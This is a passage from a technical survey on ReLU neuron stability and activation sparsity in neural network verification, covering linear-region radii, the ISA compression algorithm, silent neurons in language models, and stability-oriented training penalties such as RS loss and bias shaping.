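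A method that fixes only inactive neurons can miss most of a network's stable neurons. In Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained network, most of the stable ReLUs are active. Fixing only the ReLUs that the bounds prove inactive would leave 82% of the network's ReLUs free to switch, although a verifier has to branch on at most 11%.

### The largest ball on which no neuron switches

A more demanding question is how far one can move from x before any neuron at all changes phase. Up to that distance the network is linear and a verifier needs no binary variables. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, prove that for almost every input the network is linear on some ball around it, but their result doesn't say how large the ball is. (Their experiments concern a different kind of stability. They follow the activation patterns of fixed inputs while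 training changes the weights, and find that the patterns settle well before the weights do.)

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute the radius exactly. Let ∇z be the gradient of a neuron's pre-activation with respect to the network's input. The radius is the smallest value of

|z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖

over all the neurons in the network, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. Until some neuron switches, every pre-activation is linear in the input, so each of these ratios is the true distance to the place where that neuron would reach zero. The smallest ratio therefore gives the first switch.

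Only the smallest ratio is a guarantee, because the gradients change after the first switch and the other ratios no longer hold. For example, a second-layer neuron with z = ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.1 has zero gradient and an infinite ratio at x = 0, but it turns on at x = 0.6, after the first-layer neuron has turned on at 0.5. This can easily happen in a sparse network, where many deeper neurons get little or no input at x. Counting every neuron with a large ratio as stable therefore gives too high a count.

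The radius also tends to be tiny, because it depends on the neuron with the smallest margin among thousands. In the normal example with 10,000 neurons, the smallest margin averages about 0.00013 with 50% zeros and 0.0005 with 95%. The ball is therefore about four times as wide at the higher sparsity, but this helps little if the region to be verified has r = 0.1.

Trained networks have similarly small balls. In a plain digit classifier, Lee and colleagues measured a median radius of 0.0006. They enlarged it by adding a term to the training objective for each neuron,

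‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|),

which rewards a small gradient and a pre-activation at least 1 away from zero. The constant C sets the weight of the margin.

| Digit classifier | Test accuracy | Median radius | Largest radius | Linear regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| With the added term, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.107 | 9,986 |
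| With the added term, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The median grew about 15-fold with no visible loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. In the plain classifier, no two test images shared a linear region, but in the last classifier some regions contained several images, including similar-looking digits with different labels, such as a 1 and a 7.

The term has the same value at z = 1 and z = −1, so it does not favor zeros. The radius can increase with any level of sparsity.

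Lee and colleagues compute the gradient of every neuron by fixing the phases at their values at x, which makes the network linear, and running one input per coordinate through it, plus an input of zeros. When they estimated the gradient term from three random coordinates, each training step took about twice as long as in ordinary training. For an image classifier with about 270,000 input values, even a single radius took too much computation. They instead measured how much the gradient of the correct label's score changed within a small box around each image, and the median of the largest change fell by only 6%. The large gains on digits may not carry over to networks of that size.

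### What larger linear regions do for a verifier

Croce and colleagues use the same ratio for training and choose a measure of the gradient's length that suits the shape of the region. For a box with a limit on each coordinate, the length is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the first layer, the gradient is the weight vector, so the ratio is the margin rule solved for ε.

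Their regulariser penalises a training image if it lies too close to the boundary of its linear region or to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. It applies to many of the nearest boundaries early in training and only to the closest ones later. Pushing several boundaries away at once suits a verifier better than enlarging the ball alone, because each neuron that keeps its phase removes the need for a binary variable, even if others switch.

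Croce and colleagues tested the effect on exact verification by running the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on 1,000 digit images, with ε = 0.1 and a limit of two minutes per image. For a convolutional network with ordinary training, the run took almost 2,000 minutes, so nearly every image reached the limit. With the regulariser, the run took between 35 and 79 minutes, depending on the penalty's weight, and the verifier settled between 99.3% and 100% of the images. As the weight rose to 2, the verifier ran faster and settled more images. At a weight of 3, the network was less robust and took longer to verify.

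This comparison mixes two effects, because the regulariser also increases the distance between images and the decision boundary, which makes robustness easier to prove. A second experiment helps to separate them. Croce and colleagues trained some networks with the full penalty and others with only the decision-boundary part, then computed the average Euclidean change each network could provably withstand. An attack gives an upper limit on the same quantity.

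| Network and data | Full penalty: proved | Full penalty: attack | Decision boundary only: proved | Decision boundary only: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, digits | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| Ten hidden layers, digits | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| Ten hidden layers, traffic signs | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

On the digits, the attack had to change the images about as much in both cases, but the proved distance roughly doubled when the penalty also pushed the boundaries of the linear regions away. The networks seem about equally robust, and the one whose neurons hold their phases longer is easier to prove things about. (It also made somewhat more errors on unmodified digits, 1.51% against 0.93% with one hidden layer.)

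Sometimes every neuron keeps its phase all the way to the decision boundary, but usually at least one does not, even in networks trained for this. When all the phases hold, a linear formula gives the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input, without any branching. For a traffic-sign classifier with one hidden layer, this happened for 1.12% of test images after ordinary training and for 99.97% with the full penalty. For digits the share rose only from 0.02% to 0.20%, and for the convolutional networks it stayed below 0.1% on every dataset tested.

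### Measuring both properties on one network

A direct test of whether sparsity helps would measure both the share of zero activations and the share of unstable neurons in the same network over the same set of regions. None of the works named so far reports both figures for any network.

Muthukumar and Sulam come closest to measuring both activation sparsity and neuron stability. In a two-layer digit classifier, they found that no test image activated more than half the neurons in either layer. In separate networks with one hidden layer, they computed the share of neurons that their theory guarantees will stay off under small changes to both the input and the weights. This share fell towards zero as the permitted change to the input grew. It is a lower bound on the share of stably inactive neurons, and because it must hold for every validation image at once, the least favourable image determines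 it. They didn't count stably active neurons, so their results don't show how many neurons are unstable.

For a first layer, measuring sparsity and stability together takes little more computation than the forward pass that already produces the sparsity figure. The measurement involves recording z for each neuron, computing r from its weights, and counting how often z ≤ 0 and how often |z| < r. The same calculation is exact for the gates in a single feed-forward network of a relufied transformer, if the region is a full box around that network's input vector. The calculation doesn't cover a region defined over the text or the embeddings, because attention and normalisation then come between the region and the gates.

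The original model gives a rough estimate of the unstable share before relufication. The share of its gate pre-activations that lie within r of zero should roughly predict the unstable share, just as its share of negative pre-activations predicts the sparsity after the swap. This assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change the sizes of the weights much.

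## Neurons that are off on all the data

Some neurons are inactive on every input tested. Researchers call these neurons dead or silent. Each contributes as much to measured sparsity as a single neuron can. Such a neuron may be stably inactive, like C in the first example, or it may have an active range that the data missed, like A.

### What a sample can establish

Two inputs in a region can disprove a neuron's stability there if the neuron is on at one and off at the other. A silent neuron has already been off at one input in the region, so finding a single input there that activates it is enough. No finite sample can prove stability, because it leaves out almost all of a continuous region.

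If a neuron is off on n inputs drawn independently from a distribution, we can say with 95% confidence that it is on for at most about 3/n of that distribution. For 20 million inputs, the limit is 1.5 in 10 million. An inference engineer can treat such a neuron as off, but a service that processes a billion tokens could still activate it 150 times. A proof about a region must cover those cases, as well as inputs that the distribution never produces.

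The high-dimensional version of the circle network has a million neurons in 233 dimensions, each active only within 30° of its own direction. The probability that a random point in the ball lies that close to a given direction is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰. No feasible number of random points would activate even one neuron, so all million would look stably inactive, although all of them are unstable. Someone who knows the weights can activate any neuron by choosing the point on the ball's surface in that neuron's direction.

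### Searching for the unseen phase

Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, combine sampling with such a search. They want to shrink a network without changing its output on any valid input, and for handwritten digits they count every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 as valid. Their algorithm, ISA (Identifying Stable Activations), works as follows:

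1. Run the training set through the network. Put the neurons that were never active in a list P and those that were always active in a list Q. All the others have shown both phases, so they are unstable.
2. Encode the network as a mixed-integer program, with a binary variable aᵢ for the phase of each neuron. For each neuron in P, add a variable pᵢ with 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ aᵢ. For each neuron in Q, add a variable qᵢ with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1 − aᵢ.
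3. Search for the valid input that maximises the sum of all the pᵢ and qᵢ.
4. Whenever the solver finds an input with a positive sum, remove the neurons that showed a new phase from their lists and continue.
5. Stop when the solver proves that the maximum is 0.

pᵢ can reach 1 only if the input activates neuron i, and qᵢ only if the input turns neuron i off. The sum therefore counts the listed neurons that are in a new phase at that input. If its maximum is 0, no valid input puts any listed neuron in a new phase, so the neurons left in P are stably inactive and those left in Q are stably active.

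For the neurons A, B and C on the interval [0, 1], suppose the training set contains no input above 0.9. Initially, P contains A and C, and Q contains B. The solver finds an input such as x = 0.95, which activates A and gives a sum of 1, so ISA removes A from P. The maximum is now 0, which proves that C is stably inactive and B is stably active.

Each search with a positive result removes at least one neuron from a list, so a network with N neurons needs at most N + 1 searches. In practice, ISA needs only one run of the solver because it updates the objective during the run. It also takes a candidate input from the relaxed problem at each node of the search tree, runs the network on it, and checks for new phases. Only the final proof that the maximum is 0 requires an exhaustive search.

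ISA was faster than an earlier method that solves separate problems for each neuron. Its median speed-up was 83 times on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 183 times on classifiers of small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Checking the training set first accounted for a median factor of 3.2 of the speed-up on small digit classifiers.

Proving that a neuron is stable also takes longer than disproving it. On digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 800 neurons each, ISA took 38 seconds on average when training had used no weight penalty, and it found nothing to remove. With a moderate L1 penalty on the weights, it removed 12% of the neurons but took about 1,300 seconds on average. The unpenalized networks were probably faster to check because ordinary inputs ruled out almost every candidate, leaving little to prove. Some runs on networks with five layers of 100 neurons reached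 the three-hour limit, and a relufied Llama 7B is far beyond what ISA can handle.

### From looking stable to being stable

Serra and colleagues also measured how often the first step alone would be wrong. They listed the neurons that kept one phase on the whole training set, then checked them on the test set:

| Classifiers | Neurons that looked stable on training data | Share of these that the test set contradicted |
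|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31.93% | 1.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.86% | 0.60% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 41.98% | 1.19% |

The figures are averages and include neurons that were always active. About 99% of the apparently stable neurons also appeared stable on the test images, but this doesn't mean that 99% are stable over the whole input region. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so few of them should show anything new. The input region also contains noise, inverted digits and every other arrangement of pixel values.

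For the whole region, Serra and colleagues report how many neurons they could remove, not how many are stable. They can delete a stably inactive neuron because it always outputs 0. A stably active neuron outputs z, which the next layer still uses. They can merge it into other stably active neurons only if its weights are a linear combination of those neurons' weights. For example, if three such neurons compute x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1 and x₁ + x₂ + 3, the third output is the sum of the first two plus 1, so they can remove the third neuron. They can also fold a whole layer into the next one if it is stable, but no layer of their classifiers was entirely stable. Every neuron removed from these classifiers is therefore stable, but many stable neurons may remain.

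These are their results for classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Dataset | Weight of the L1 penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 97.92% | 0% |
| MNIST | 0.0002 | 97.91% | 18% |
| MNIST | 0.0004 | 97.28% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 54.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 53.6% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0004 | 46.3% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 25.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.00005 | 24% | 36% |
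| CIFAR-100 | 0.0004 | 19% | 53% |

Without the penalty, almost no neuron was stably inactive over the region. In the first layer, if every pixel can range from 0 to 1, a neuron's pre-activation is largest when the pixels with positive weights are 1 and the rest are 0. It then equals the bias plus the sum of the positive weights, so a neuron with hundreds of positive weights needs a very negative bias to stay off. An L1 penalty pulls the weights towards zero, so a less negative bias is enough.

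On the digits, an average of 32% of neurons looked stable on the training data, but the average share removed never exceeded 24% for any network size or penalty. The remaining neurons were either stably active ones that couldn't be merged or ones that some image outside the training set would switch on or off. The removal figures don't separate these two groups.

Serra and colleagues also tried a smaller region, in which an image's pixel values had to sum to between 15 and 320, the range in the data, instead of between 0 and 784. This region still contains far more than digits, but it excludes images that are almost entirely white or black. ISA ran faster in 69.6% of cases, and its geometric mean running time fell by 17.7%.

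Heavy regularisation can make nearly every neuron stable. In networks trained to reproduce their input image, Serra and colleagues could remove 89% to 95% of the neurons with the strongest penalty, but the reconstruction error roughly doubled. In most of these networks, every hidden neuron was stable. In a few, the output layer was stable too, so the whole network was a single linear function on the region. Such a network is trivial to verify, but it may have lost nonlinearity that it needed.

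Weight size doesn't show which neurons can be removed. A common compression method deletes the smallest weights first, but some weights attached to stably inactive neurons were so large that this method would have reached them only after deleting about 99% of the network.

### Silent neurons in language models

Language models can have many more silent neurons than these classifiers. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran the OPT models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopaedia articles, court opinions, medical abstracts, mathematics and computer code. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, over 70% of the feed-forward neurons never activated. The larger models had more silent neurons than the smaller ones, and their remaining neurons activated less often.

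The dead neurons are all in the first half of the network. This helps explain why about half the neurons in OPT-6.7B were still unused after 150 tokens. Dead neurons probably account for some of the unused neurons in the early layers. Almost every neuron in the later layers activates on some text, so the cause there must be reuse or rare activation. Dead neurons may also be why the early layers of OPT-66B stay sparse in large batches.

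Voita and colleagues leave open whether the dead neurons can never activate or activate only on patterns too rare to appear in their sample. Other neurons in the same layers make the second explanation plausible. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, neurons that respond almost exclusively to a handful of tokens. One responds to "weather", capitalized or not, and would have counted as dead in a sample that didn't contain the word.

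Other neurons activate only at the first few token positions, regardless of the text. They would look dead in a sample that excluded the beginnings of documents.

For some models, a simple calculation can prove that a neuron is stably inactive on every possible text. Suppose a normalisation layer rescales the vector that enters the feed-forward network, so that its d entries have a Euclidean length of at most √d. If we absorb the layer's learned scale and shift into the neuron's weights w and bias b, then

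z ≤ √d · ‖w‖ + b.

If b ≤ −√d · ‖w‖, the neuron can never activate, and checking this requires only the weights.

Few silent neurons are likely to pass this test. If the normalised vector pointed in a random direction, z would be roughly normally distributed around b with standard deviation ‖w‖. A neuron with b = −6‖w‖ would then activate about once in a billion tokens and would almost certainly look dead in a sample of 20 million. But with d = 4,096, the test requires b ≤ −64‖w‖. A neuron with b between these two values would also look dead in the sample, even though some vector of the permitted length would activate it. It is much harder to determine whether any text produces that vector, because that depends on all the earlier layers.

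The gates in a relufied Llama have no biases, and its normalisation layers add no shift, so b is 0. Therefore, no gate with non-zero weights can pass the test, even if it stays off on every existing text.

### Proving, editing and assuming

A neuron that is off on all the data still needs a binary variable if the bounds don't prove it stable over the input region. Two methods avoid the variable without proving stability, but both change what the proof covers.

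The earlier network adds up the outputs of A, B and C on [0, 1]. The data contain no inputs above 0.9, so A is off on all of them. The network's output at x = 1 is 2.1, so the claim that its output never exceeds 2.05 is false.

| Treatment of A | What the verifier writes | What a proof covers | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that it is stable | h = 0, if bounds show z ≤ 0 | original network, whole region | the bounds can't show it, because z reaches 0.1 |
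| Edit it out of the network | h = 0 | edited network, whole region | true, because the edited output is x + 1, at most 2 |
| Assume that it is off | h = 0 and z ≤ 0 | original network, only where A is off | true for x ≤ 0.9, where the output is at most 1.9 |

The last two rows differ by a single constraint, z ≤ 0. Both proofs are correct, but neither establishes the claim for the original network on the whole interval. If someone set h = 0 because A was off on all the data, and then reported the result as a proof about the original network, the reported claim would be false.

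### Editing the network

Xiao and colleagues applied ReLU pruning to their digit classifier. If a ReLU was in one of its phases less than 10% of the time, they fixed it in the other. A ReLU that is rarely active becomes the constant 0, and one that is rarely inactive becomes the linear function z. This criterion covers many more neurons than the silent ones, because a neuron can change phase on some of the data and still meet it.

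| Digit classifier, ε = 0.1 | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.71 s |
| After ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.43 s |

The edit nearly halved the solve time and barely changed the accuracy. But the 91.58% figure is for the edited classifier, so anyone who wants to rely on these proofs has to deploy that version, even though the original is about as accurate.

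We can still use a proof about the edited network to draw conclusions about the original if we can bound the difference between their outputs. Removing A changes the output by at most 0.1, the largest value that A can produce. Since the edited network's output never exceeds 2, the original's never exceeds 2.1. In general, if a neuron in the last hidden layer has an upper bound u > 0 and an outgoing weight v, fixing it at 0 changes the output by at most |v|·u. A claim therefore holds for the original network if the edited one satisfies it by a margin of at least |v|·u. If we edit several neurons in that layer, these amounts add up, so this method is likely to work only for a few neurons or for ones with very small upper bounds.

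Linearity grafting is more flexible than fixing a ReLU at 0. It replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions and trains the slope and intercept of each one to recover accuracy. Fixing a ReLU at 0 is the special case in which both are zero. The verifier needs no binary variable for a grafted neuron, whatever its slope, but the proof covers only the grafted network, not the original.

For networks too large for ISA, Serra and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut of removing every neuron that looked stable on the training set. The 1% contradicted by the test set shows how often this would be wrong even on ordinary images. That error may be acceptable to a compression engineer, but a verifier can no longer treat the compression as exact, because removing those neurons can change what the network computes.

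### Writing the phases into the property

The remaining option keeps the original network and restricts the inputs that the proof covers. Geng, Le and colleagues developed it in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) because the usual input regions are so small. The largest ε for digits in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, but even the closest two images of the same digit in the dataset differ by much more than that in some pixel. Proofs about the regions around all the training images would therefore cover none of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) makes the same criticism of regions defined by adding noise to one reference input.

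Geng and colleagues define a region by the phases of the network's neurons. Their neural activation pattern lists some neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. (Elsewhere, an activation pattern usually gives the phase of every neuron.) An input follows the pattern if all the listed neurons are in their required phases. Human experts write most specifications, according to *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024), but a short program can extract these patterns from data.

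To build the pattern for a digit, the program computes the share of that digit's training images on which each neuron is active. It lists the neuron as active if the share is at least δ, and as inactive if the share is at most 1 − δ. With δ = 1, the pattern contains only neurons that never changed phase on those images, including every neuron that was inactive on the whole training set. Lowering δ adds neurons, so fewer inputs follow the pattern.

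The verifier then has to prove that every input following the pattern gets the right label. Geng and colleagues replace the ReLU with h = z and z ≥ 0 for each neuron listed as active, and with h = 0 and z ≤ 0 for each neuron listed as inactive, so the verifier never has to branch on these neurons.

They applied this to a network with four layers of 256 neurons. For the digit 1, the choice of δ had a large effect:

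| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern, out of 1,135 | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, the verifier proved that the network labels every input that follows the pattern as 1. The proof uses no ε, so it covers 84% of the test images of a 1, along with many images outside the dataset. For the other nine digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow their digit's pattern at this δ.

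With δ = 1, the pattern includes only the phases that held on all the training images of a digit, and for this network those were too few to give a useful proof. Even when Geng and colleagues also required the input to be within 0.2 of one particular image, the verifier could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels. For any pair of digits, they could also construct an input that follows both patterns. With δ = 0.99, the pattern also includes phases that held on 99% of the images, and this was enough to prove that no input follows the patterns of two digits.

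The δ = 1 patterns are another case where behavior on a sample did not hold for all inputs. Across all ten digits, 251 of the 10,000 test images (2.5%) put at least one neuron in a different phase from the one it had on every training image of the same digit. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, no pattern existed at δ = 1, presumably because no neuron stayed in one phase on all the training images of a class.

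Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with ordinary ε-regions. They took seven images of digits for which the competition had found counterexamples and added the δ = 0.99 pattern as a condition. The verifier then proved all seven robust at ε = 0.05 and six of them at ε = 0.3. The network hadn't changed and still misclassified the counterexamples, but the new property excluded them because they didn't follow the pattern. "Robust at ε = 0.3" is therefore misleading without the condition.

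The condition is easy to check when the network is in use, because one run gives the phase of every neuron and so shows whether the input follows the pattern. If it does, the proof applies to that input. Otherwise, the system can treat the output as unverified and, for example, pass the case to a person. An inference engine that uses a predictor to skip inactive neurons can't perform this check, because it never computes the pre-activations of the neurons it skips. Computing them for the check would lose some of the speed that sparsity provides.

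A verifier can also remove the assumption later by proving the claim for the inputs that it excluded. With one silent neuron, the verifier solves a second problem with the constraint z ≥ 0. If no input in the region satisfies z > 0, the neuron is stable. With k silent neurons, the excluded inputs divide into k cases, according to which neuron in a fixed order is the first to be active. Each case leaves the later neurons undecided, so the verifier may have to branch further. In the worst case this is as slow as ordinary branch and bound, but it may be quick if the silent neurons are active only in very small parts of the region.

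## Training for stable neurons and training for zeros

Fixing a rarely used ReLU after training changes the network, and adding its phase to the property narrows what a proof covers. Another option is to train the network so that more of its neurons keep one phase, and then verify it unchanged. Engineers who want fast inference train for zeros instead, often with an L1 penalty on the activations, as in ProSparse. Both kinds of training can add a term to the loss, but the two terms affect a neuron differently.

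### What each penalty does to a neuron

An L1 penalty on activations adds λ·max(0, z) to the loss for each neuron at each sampled input. Its gradient with respect to z is λ if the neuron is on at that input and 0 if it is off. Once z is negative, the penalty is the same at −0.001 as at −3, so it builds no margin. Averaged over the data, its pull on the neuron's bias is λ times the share of inputs that activate the neuron. The pull weakens as activations get rarer, and it vanishes when the neuron is off on all the data. (Margins can still grow as a by-product, because lowering the bias to reduce the output at one input lowers z at every other input too.)

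Xiao and colleagues designed a penalty for stability, which they call RS loss. For each neuron and each training image, it uses bounds l and u on the pre-activation over the whole region around the image:

RS loss = −tanh(1 + l·u),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If the bounds have the same sign, their product is positive and the loss is close to −1. If the signs differ, the product is negative and the loss can rise to almost 1. Xiao and colleagues started from the product of the two signs, which shows exactly whether a neuron is decided. But that product is flat except where it jumps, so it gives training no gradient to follow, and they replaced it with this smooth version.

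If m is the midpoint between the bounds l and u, and r is half the distance between them, then l·u = m² − r². Training can therefore lower the RS loss by moving the midpoint away from zero or by narrowing the bounds. For a first-layer neuron, m is the pre-activation at the image itself and r is the quantity in the earlier margin rule.

Neurons A and B from the first example differ only in their bias. Both compute ReLU(x + b) on the interval [0, 1], with b = −0.9 for A and b = 1 for B. For uniform data and different values of b, the two penalties behave as follows:

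| b | Range of z | Average output | Effect of the L1 penalty on b | RS loss | Effect of RS loss on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (B) | 1 to 2 | 1.5 | lowers it | −0.995 | raises it slightly |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | lowers it | −0.762 | raises it |
| −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.125 | lowers it, at half strength | −0.635 | none |
| −0.9 (A) | −0.9 to 0.1 | 0.005 | lowers it, at a tenth of full strength | −0.721 | lowers it |
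| −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 | none | −0.762 | lowers it |
| −2 | −2 to −1 | 0 | none | −0.995 | lowers it slightly |

On its own, the L1 penalty would push B's output to zero, taking B from stably active into the unstable range on the way. RS loss keeps B active. It also moves A down and continues after A becomes stable at b = −1, which builds a margin. If the data contained no input above 0.9, the L1 penalty would not move A, but RS loss would be unchanged because it depends on the input region.

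### Three pairs of bounds

Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, objects that RS loss does not account for how far a neuron is from being stable. Tsay proposes penalizing that distance instead, calculated as the smaller of max(0, −l) and max(0, u). The paper also proposes a penalty on the width of the bounds, u − l.

| Bounds (l, u) | Binary variable? | RS loss | Distance to stability | Width |
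|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 3) | yes | 0.9999 | 2 | 5 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | yes | −0.757 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (1, 2) | no | −0.995 | 0 | 1 |

RS loss is highest for the first neuron, as it should be, but tanh is almost flat there. Raising l from −2 to −1.9 lowers Tsay's distance by 0.1 but RS loss by less than 0.0001, so RS loss does very little to stabilize a neuron that is far from stable.

The second neuron still needs a binary variable, although its RS loss is nearly the same as the −0.762 of a neuron that is only just stable. It does less harm than the first neuron because its triangle allows an error of at most 0.05, compared with 1.2. For the third neuron, RS loss still has a nonzero slope, so training on it increases the margin, while Tsay's distance and its slope are both zero. The width penalty does not depend on signs and is higher for the stable third neuron than for the undecided second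 one. Tsay therefore treats the two penalties as complementary.

Rescaling a neuron can lower any of these penalties without fixing its phase. For any positive c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), so dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 20 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 20 leaves the network's output unchanged. Bounds of (−2, 3) then become (−0.1, 0.15), and the RS loss drops from almost 1 to −0.755. The L1 penalty on the neuron's activations falls by a factor of 20, but there are no new zeros. A penalty on the weights discourages this rescaling because the outgoing weights grow. Since the loss can fall without more neurons becoming stable or more activations becoming zero, checking whether training worked requires counting the undecided neurons or the zeros.

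Tsay uses small networks to stand in for complicated functions in optimisation, where a solver searches a fixed box of inputs for the network's best output. A third penalty in the paper measures how far the output can deviate from its true value at a training input under the relaxed constraints. With these penalties, solve times were up to four orders of magnitude shorter than for networks trained without any regularisation, and accuracy was competitive. This comparison doesn't show how much the new penalties add to the effect of an ordinary weight penalty.

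### How much of the gain came from weight sparsity

The results of Xiao and colleagues allow this comparison because each row of the table adds one method to the row above. Their digit classifier has 4,804 ReLUs, and every row uses ε = 0.1.

| Training | Test accuracy | Undecided ReLUs | Mean solve time | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19% |
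| + L1 penalty on the weights | 99.00% | 505 | 22.0 s | 82.17% |
| + removal of small weights | 98.99% | 503 | 11.7 s | 89.13% |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 278 | 6.43 s | 91.58% |
| + RS loss | 98.68% | 101 | 0.49 s | 94.33% |

(As noted earlier, the first row covers only 100 images, with a longer time limit.)

Most of the improvement came before RS loss was added, but the second row doesn't isolate the effect of weight sparsity, because the weight penalty also removed two thirds of the undecided neurons. The margin rule suggests that this happened because an L1 penalty favours neurons with a smaller r, which keep their phase over a larger region. For example, a neuron with 100 weights of size 0.1 and a neuron with a single weight of 1 have weight vectors of the same Euclidean length, but r is 10ε for the first and ε for the second.

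Removing the small weights better isolates the effect of weight sparsity. It barely changed the number of undecided neurons but nearly halved the solve time. It also cut the time for computing bounds and setting up the problem, which is not included in the table, from 79 to 19 seconds.

RS loss then reduced the undecided count by almost two thirds and made solving 13 times faster. The total time per image fell only about threefold, from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, because setting up the problem still took 5.0 seconds, down from 9.6. For digits with ε = 0.2 and 0.3, the solve time fell by factors of 8 and 4.

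Those figures come from RS loss weights that lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In a separate comparison at ε = 0.1, Xiao and colleagues varied only the weight on RS loss. The network with the heaviest weight had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as the one without RS loss and was verified 65 times faster, but its accuracy was one percentage point lower.

### More proofs from a less accurate network

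RS loss reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. The last column below gives an upper bound on the share of robust images, based on the counterexamples that an attack or the verifier found.

| Network | Test accuracy | Undecided ReLUs | Mean solve time | Proved robust | At most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2/255, without RS loss | 64.64% | 360 | 21.8 s | 45.53% | 50.23% |
| ε = 2/255, with RS loss | 61.12% | 234 | 13.5 s | 45.93% | 47.79% |
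| ε = 8/255, without RS loss | 50.69% | 666 | 82.9 s | 7.09% | 31.28% |
| ε = 8/255, with RS loss | 40.45% | 54 | 22.3 s | 20.27% | 22.74% |

At ε = 8/255, the share of images proved robust nearly tripled, while test accuracy fell by ten points. The network with RS loss isn't necessarily more robust, since its true robustness lies between 20.27% and 22.74%, while the other network's could be anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to faster verification, which let the verifier finish many more proofs within its two-minute limit.

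A third network for ε = 8/255 was trained using RS loss with looser bounds, computed by plain interval arithmetic. It had 278 undecided ReLUs, 46.19% test accuracy and 18.90% of images proved robust. Compared with this network, the one with 54 undecided ReLUs had only 1.4 percentage points more images proved robust, and its test accuracy was 5.7 points lower. RS loss with looser bounds did not always reduce the number of undecided ReLUs. For digits at ε = 0.2, the network trained this way had 217, compared with 198 for the network trained without RS loss.

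With interval bounds, RS loss acts on every unstable neuron, but also on stable neurons whose computed bounds include both signs, like D in the earlier example. This constrains the network unnecessarily. Xiao and colleagues warn that too much weight on RS loss reduces the network's capacity and can lower even the provable accuracy. They suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than a digit classifier.

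### Bias shaping and stable pruning

In *Training for Verification* (2024), Xu, Mozumder and colleagues introduce two methods that change the parameters directly. The first, bias shaping, interrupts training every few batches and does the following:

1. Estimate l and u for every neuron.
2. Rank the undecided neurons by their distance to stability, the smaller of −l and u.
3. Select a small share of them, such as the closest 2% or 5%, and leave out any whose distance exceeds a threshold.
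4. If u is the smaller distance, subtract u from the neuron's bias. Otherwise, add −l to it.

Neuron A's pre-activation has bounds of −0.9 and 0.1 on [0, 1], so bias shaping lowers the bias by 0.1. The pre-activation then never exceeds 0, and the neuron's output changes by at most 0.1. For a neuron with bounds of −0.2 and 2.2, bias shaping raises the bias by 0.2, which makes the neuron stably active. Training then continues, so the other parameters can compensate. Each shift moves the nearer bound only to zero, so the next training step can make the neuron unstable again.

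Stable pruning ranks undecided neurons by u alone and sets the weights and bias of those with the smallest u to zero. It would remove A early and the neuron with bounds of −0.2 and 2.2 much later, because that neuron is close to being stably active and far from being stably inactive. Stable pruning resembles the ReLU pruning described earlier, but it selects neurons by their estimated bounds, and training continues afterwards. It also produces zeros, while bias shaping can leave a neuron in either phase.

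### Sampled estimates and propagated bounds

Bias shaping, stable pruning and RS loss all need values for l and u during training. Xu and colleagues tried each of the three with six ways of estimating them, which makes 18 combinations:

| Estimator | Source of l and u |
|---|---|
| SDD | pre-activations on the training batch itself |
| SAD | extra runs on sampled inputs near the training images |
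| NIP | interval arithmetic |
| SIP | intervals that keep formulas in the input through the layers |
| ALR | linear relaxation |
| ALRo | linear relaxation with optimised slopes |

The first two use samples and can miss a phase that occurs, while the other four propagate bounds and can include a phase that never occurs. Neither error makes a later proof unsound, because the verifier computes its own bounds on the finished network.

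Xu and colleagues found that about 90% of the problems in the 2022 verification competition took less than 30 seconds, so they made harder ones by choosing values of ε near the point where about as many claims were true as false. They trained three networks with every combination and five random seeds, and ran three leading verifiers (α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum) with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

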